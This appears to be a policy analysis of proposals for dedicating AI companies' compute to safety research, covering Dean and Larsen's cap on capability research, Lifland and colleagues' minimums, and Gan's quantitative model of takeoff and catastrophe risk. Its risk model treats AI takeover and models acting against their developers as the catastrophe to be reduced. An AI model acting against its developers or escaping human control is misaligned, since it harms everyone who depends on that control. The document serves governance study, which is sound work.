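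Some safety compute goes to monitoring rather than research. OpenAI said in August that its new safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). A company that counts monitoring as safety work will report using a much higher share of its compute for safety than one that doesn't, even if both do the same research.

Most proposals ask for far more than 6%. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had then. Gan notes that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in *Science* in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. That share isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 6%, because budgets also pay for salaries and ethical use is broader than safety.

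In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, the pseudonymous writer ptd (2026) suggests a compromise in which companies would give safety 25% of their compute by the time their models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. They would give more after that. GPT-6 Astra scores 169. ptd bases the 25% on nuclear plants, which often spend 20% to 30% of their capital costs on safety. The comparison is loose, because engineers know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody knows what aligning superintelligence would take. ptd admits that the demand is too small, but thinks companies might accept it and that it would set a precedent.

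A target for safety compute doesn't specify whether customers or capability research should give up that compute. In the White House Accord, six AI and chip companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, but Gan points out that the accord sets aside no compute for safety research, so it doesn't settle the question either.

### Capping capability research

Dean and Larsen would take the compute from capability research. Their November 2026 proposal for the AI Futures Project would have companies first disclose how they use their compute and have an auditor check it, then cut the share that goes to capability research.

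A company would first log every job on its chips, including who ran it and for how long. It would convert hours on different chips into a common unit, then use AI and human reviewers to separate capability work from everything else. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the totals about every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company doesn't count as capability work. They want the figures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later in financial disclosures, where the company would be liable for misreporting.

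They illustrate the cut with an imaginary company.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The columns add up to slightly less than 100%. The remainder is probably customer conversations that the company later trains on, since Dean and Larsen put total capability work at 66% before the cut and 20% after it.

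In Dean and Larsen's imaginary company, capability research's share of compute falls by 45 points, and customers get 32 of them. Deployment and safety research both get more compute, so the complaint that products take chips from safety doesn't apply. But the shares for customers, classifiers and other research all grow by a factor of about 2.7. Dean and Larsen seem to have divided the freed compute in proportion to existing shares, without estimating how much safety researchers could use.

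There are good reasons to give customers so much of the compute. Lifland and colleagues, who made an earlier proposal for the same group in August, point out that serving customers lets companies keep earning money while they slow down. Westover and Sheffield add that giving outsiders access spreads both power and information about what models can do. The think tank IFP also suggests moving compute and talent towards running models and building applications, but only if automated AI research passes a threshold of severe risk.

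But deployment can also cause harm. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof proposes limiting research compute but also taxing deployment once models reach certain capabilities. The essay gives mass unemployment as one possible reason to slow down, and selling more AI could make unemployment worse. Customers can also help a company get around a cap. For example, another firm could use the company's model to generate training data and sell it back. Lifland and colleagues would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' conversations.

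### How much time a cap would buy

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion," the period of extremely fast AI progress they expect, by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they say governments should use the time to set up something more durable. They published quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and they aren't very confident in any particular detail.

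A cap on research compute also reduces a problem with training delays. During a delay, researchers keep finding better methods, which they can use all at once later. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls this a software overhang and warns that somebody could steal the unused methods in the meantime. Researchers with less compute for experiments find fewer such methods.

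Lifland argues that nearly every way of slowing AI down needs audited compute figures. Even a waiting period before internal use requires someone to check that the company isn't running the new model on chips the auditors can't see.

Dean and Larsen concede that their basic audit method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a cap gives companies a strong reason to mislabel jobs or use outside chips. They think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a company with a 15% cap could be using 21%.

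In the stricter August proposal, Lifland and colleagues suggested that companies might have to use at least 70% of their compute for customers and 25% for safety, leaving at most 5% for capability research. They also noted that under any constant share, most of the extra time comes while models are still relatively weak. They would rather have it later, when the danger is greater and stronger AI can help with alignment.

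### Gan's model

Gan doesn't assume that capability research should give up the compute. He asks which source reduces risk more for each unit of service that customers lose. If $x$, $s$ and $i$ are the shares of compute for capability research, safety research and customers, then

$$x+s+i=1$$

Gan's example starts with 50% of compute for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. Safety's share can grow only if one of the other two shrinks.

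Capability, $F$, runs from 0, when AI can fully automate coding, to 1, when it surpasses top experts at nearly everything. It grows at the rate

$$\frac{dF}{dt}=\phi(F)(xK)^{\varepsilon}$$

Here $K$ is the company's total compute, which doubles every six months. The factor $\phi(F)$ rises as AI gets better at research, and $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly progress depends on compute. Gan sets $\varepsilon$ to 1/2, so halving the compute for research slows progress by about 29%.

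Suppose the company cuts capability research from 50% to 40% of its compute. At the original share, takeoff lasts 18 months. Because compute doubles every six months and $\varepsilon$ is 1/2, research capacity doubles every 12 months. The new length, $T$, therefore satisfies

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4}{0.5}}\left(2^{T/12}-1\right)=2^{18/12}-1$$

The right side is about 1.83 and the square root is about 0.894, so $2^{T/12}$ is about 3.04 and $T$ is about 19.3 months. Gan doesn't work out this case, but it follows from his equation. Cutting research compute by a fifth delays the end of takeoff by only about five weeks. In Gan's example, halving the research share delays it by 4.1 months. That delay would be 7.5 months if the company's compute weren't growing. It is shorter because a company that progresses more slowly has more chips by the time it reaches each later stage.

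The same equation allows a rough check on Dean and Larsen's estimate of a one-year delay. If a company cut capability research from 64% to 15% throughout an 18-month takeoff, takeoff would last about 27 months. That nine-month delay is reasonably close to their estimate, especially since their cap could start before takeoff. But the two estimates aren't independent, because Gan took the 18-month figure from the AI Futures Project.

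### Two kinds of danger

The catastrophe in Gan's model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. At any moment, the risk per month is

$$\left[h(F)+k(F)\frac{dF}{dt}\right]e^{-S}$$

The first term, $h(F)$, is what Gan calls state risk, the risk that a model of a given capability will act against its developers during another month of use. The second term is step risk, the danger of training a stronger model. It depends on how much capability increases, not on how long the increase takes. $S$ is accumulated safety knowledge, which reduces both risks by the same proportion.

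If a company slows capability research, its models spend longer at each dangerous level, which adds state risk, but its safety researchers also have longer to learn before the next level. In Gan's main example the extra learning matters more, and moving a point of compute to safety from capability research removes 25% more risk than moving a point from customers. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as he assumes, taking the compute from customers would remove more risk, because slowing capability research would mean spending longer with dangerous models while learning little.

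Customers lose something whether the company takes compute from them or from capability research. Taking it from them reduces their service during takeoff, while taking it from research delays both better models and the chips that research frees when takeoff ends. Gan limits the total loss with a "service budget", which in his main example is 11.5% of the service customers would have received during takeoff, or about two months' worth. He also limits the delay to any stage of capability to 12 months, because a rival could catch up.

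### Why 63.5% is the dividing line

Gan assumes that capability research stops when takeoff ends. If the chips used for that research can immediately serve customers, customers' share of the compute rises to 95%, with 5% left for safety. Ending takeoff sooner is then very valuable to customers. But chips that a company bought or leased for training may be poorly suited to serving customers. If none of the freed chips can be used for this, customers' share stays at 45% and they lose much less by waiting for takeoff to end.

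The table compares the two cases for a company that has already used the service budget to raise safety's share to about 15%. Gan measures the value of service as the square root of its compute, so quadrupling the compute doubles the value.

| | Freed chips can serve customers | Freed chips can't serve customers |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' share of compute after takeoff | 95% | 45% |
| Increase in the value of service when takeoff ends | 64% | 13% |
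| Risk removed per unit of lost service, if customers give up compute | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| Risk removed per unit of lost service, if capability research does | 0.062 | 0.111 |

Taking more compute from customers is better in the first case, and taking it from capability research is better in the second. The two are equally good if the value of service rises by 34% when takeoff ends. Customers have 35.2% of the compute at this point, so a 34% rise would require their share to reach $0.352\times1.343^2$, or 63.5%.

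It is hard to imagine a company stopping capability research completely at the end of takeoff. AI that surpasses top experts would still fall short of the superintelligence several companies want to build, so they would probably use many of the chips to continue that research. If that left customers with less than 63.5%, the comparison would favour taking compute from research.

### How much the risk falls

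If the company takes ten percentage points of its compute from customers for the whole of takeoff, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. The chance falls further if the company gives up the same total amount of customer service but does so early. In the best version Gan tested, the company starts with more than a third of its compute on safety and gradually returns to 5% by the time it is halfway to the final level of capability, which lowers the chance of catastrophe to 51%. If the chance would have been 25% at full speed, it falls to 14%.

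Early safety work protects against all the danger that follows, and customers lose less from it because the company's models and chips are worth less to them at that stage. A much simpler plan works nearly as well. The company uses about 26% of its compute for safety until it is 30% of the way to the final level, then goes back to 5%. Under this plan, the chance of catastrophe is 52%.

This conflicts with the AI Futures Project's preference for slowing down late. Gan assumes that a month of safety research is equally productive throughout takeoff, but Lifland and colleagues expect stronger AI to make it more productive. Gan shows that giving safety a growing share of compute relative to customers could make sense only if safety research became more than about three times as productive over takeoff, and even that might not be enough. A tenfold gain from AI could therefore reverse his advice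 on timing.

With the early plan, also cutting capability research lowers the final risk by less than one percentage point in both cases in the table. The choice matters more when society wants a larger safety effort, because each further point taken from customers hurts them more. Once the service budget exceeds about 30%, capability research should give up some compute even if customers can use every chip it frees.

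### When the answer reverses

Taking a percentage point of compute from research causes less delay if research already has a large share. Gan finds that once that share exceeds 64%, the compute should come from capability research whatever happens to the chips afterwards. At least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to things other than paying customers. Based on these figures, Gan concludes that extra safety compute should come from capability research.

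The figure is only a rough guide to the research share because it includes free users and measures dollars instead of chips. The true share could be below 64%, as it may have been in 2025, when the same calculation gave at least 62%. OpenAI's estimated share in 2025, about half, is well below 64%. Gan also argues that Anthropic already gives up sales because demand has exceeded its capacity, so it must value research compute more than those sales. Part of that value is staying ahead of rivals, which matters to Anthropic but does little to reduce the risk to everyone else.

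His result also depends on how quickly extra service loses value. The square root implies that customers would buy about 2% more AI use if the price fell by 1%, but Gan cites estimates of just over 1% more, at least in the short run. With the lower figure, customers in his model gain so little from extra service after takeoff that capability research should give up the compute in every case. The main example's conclusion that customers should give it up therefore depends on a convenient assumption that the available evidence doesn't support.

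Anthropic's remark that safety research needs relatively little compute also suggests that capability research should be what gives up compute. Gan assumes that half of what safety researchers ordinarily learn requires no dedicated compute. If the share were nine tenths, more chips would help them little, but slower capability research would still give them more time to learn. Capability research should then give up compute even if customers could use all the freed chips.

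Taking the compute from customers is better if progress depends much more strongly on compute, with $\varepsilon$ above 0.85, or if research has less than 42% of the compute. In either case, cutting research causes too much delay. Overall, though, the evidence Gan cites on demand and on Anthropic's accounts supports cutting capability research more strongly than his main example does.

### Invented risks and a single company

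Lifland and colleagues assumed, "for the sake of example," that takeoff would last 18 months and that the chance of catastrophe would be 75%, falling to 40% if regulators kept companies below a limit on risk. Gan treats the 40% as the result of a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff and uses it to calculate how productive safety research is. He acknowledges that this is his own choice and that it makes safety research productive in his calculation.

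The choice greatly affects the results. If safety research were a quarter as productive, a similar plan with constant shares would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 98% to 97%. The dividing line moves much less, to about 54%, and is the same whether the original risk is 75% or 25%. Gan's paper is therefore more useful for deciding who should give up compute than for predicting how much safer the world would be.

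Gan also considers only one company. Customers who got less service from Anthropic could go to OpenAI, so they would lose less than Gan calculates, but Anthropic would lose revenue, possibly to a company that spends less on safety. If Anthropic cut capability research instead, it might fall behind its competitors. Either cut puts a company acting alone at a disadvantage, which is a reason to apply the same rule to every frontier company.

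A company's stock of chips isn't completely fixed. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. A rich company could rent more chips for safety research without taking any from customers, though this will get harder if frontier companies end up using most of the world's supply. According to Epoch AI, a company whose stock of chips grows more slowly can still make its training runs five times larger each year for another year or two by giving training a bigger share. Without a rule to prevent this, safety researchers and customers could both lose compute in those years.

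### Safety work that also improves capabilities

All of these shares depend on telling safety research from capability research. Gan tested how much this matters by supposing that a regulator has to fix the shares before knowing how safety research works. If safety research doesn't also advance capabilities, the chance of catastrophe at the main service budget is at most 0.15 percentage points higher than if the regulator had known. If each unit of safety compute advances capabilities as much as a fifth of a unit of capability research would, the increase can reach 5.9 points. A regulator would therefore gain more from learning whether safety projects also improve capabilities than from learning exactly how productive they are.

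Lifland and colleagues doubt that regulators can make this distinction, because companies will know more about their own research. They would instead require companies to publish the code and results of work that counts towards the safety minimum. A company that used this compute for capability research would then pay for all of the work but share the benefits with its competitors. The minimum would start at perhaps 5% and rise to about 25% if the work produced more safety than capability.

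A company won't want to use its best methods in experiments it has to publish, so its researchers may end up studying systems unlike the ones it runs. Lifland and colleagues would let auditors approve exceptions to the publication requirement, for example for code that reveals a model's design.

They would also let companies meet the minimum by donating compute to safety nonprofits. Five per cent of what OpenAI committed to spend on compute in 2026 would be $2.5 billion, more than 80 times LawZero's initial donations. Donations of that size would remove much of the disadvantage of working outside a frontier company, though the nonprofits would still need access to the company's models.
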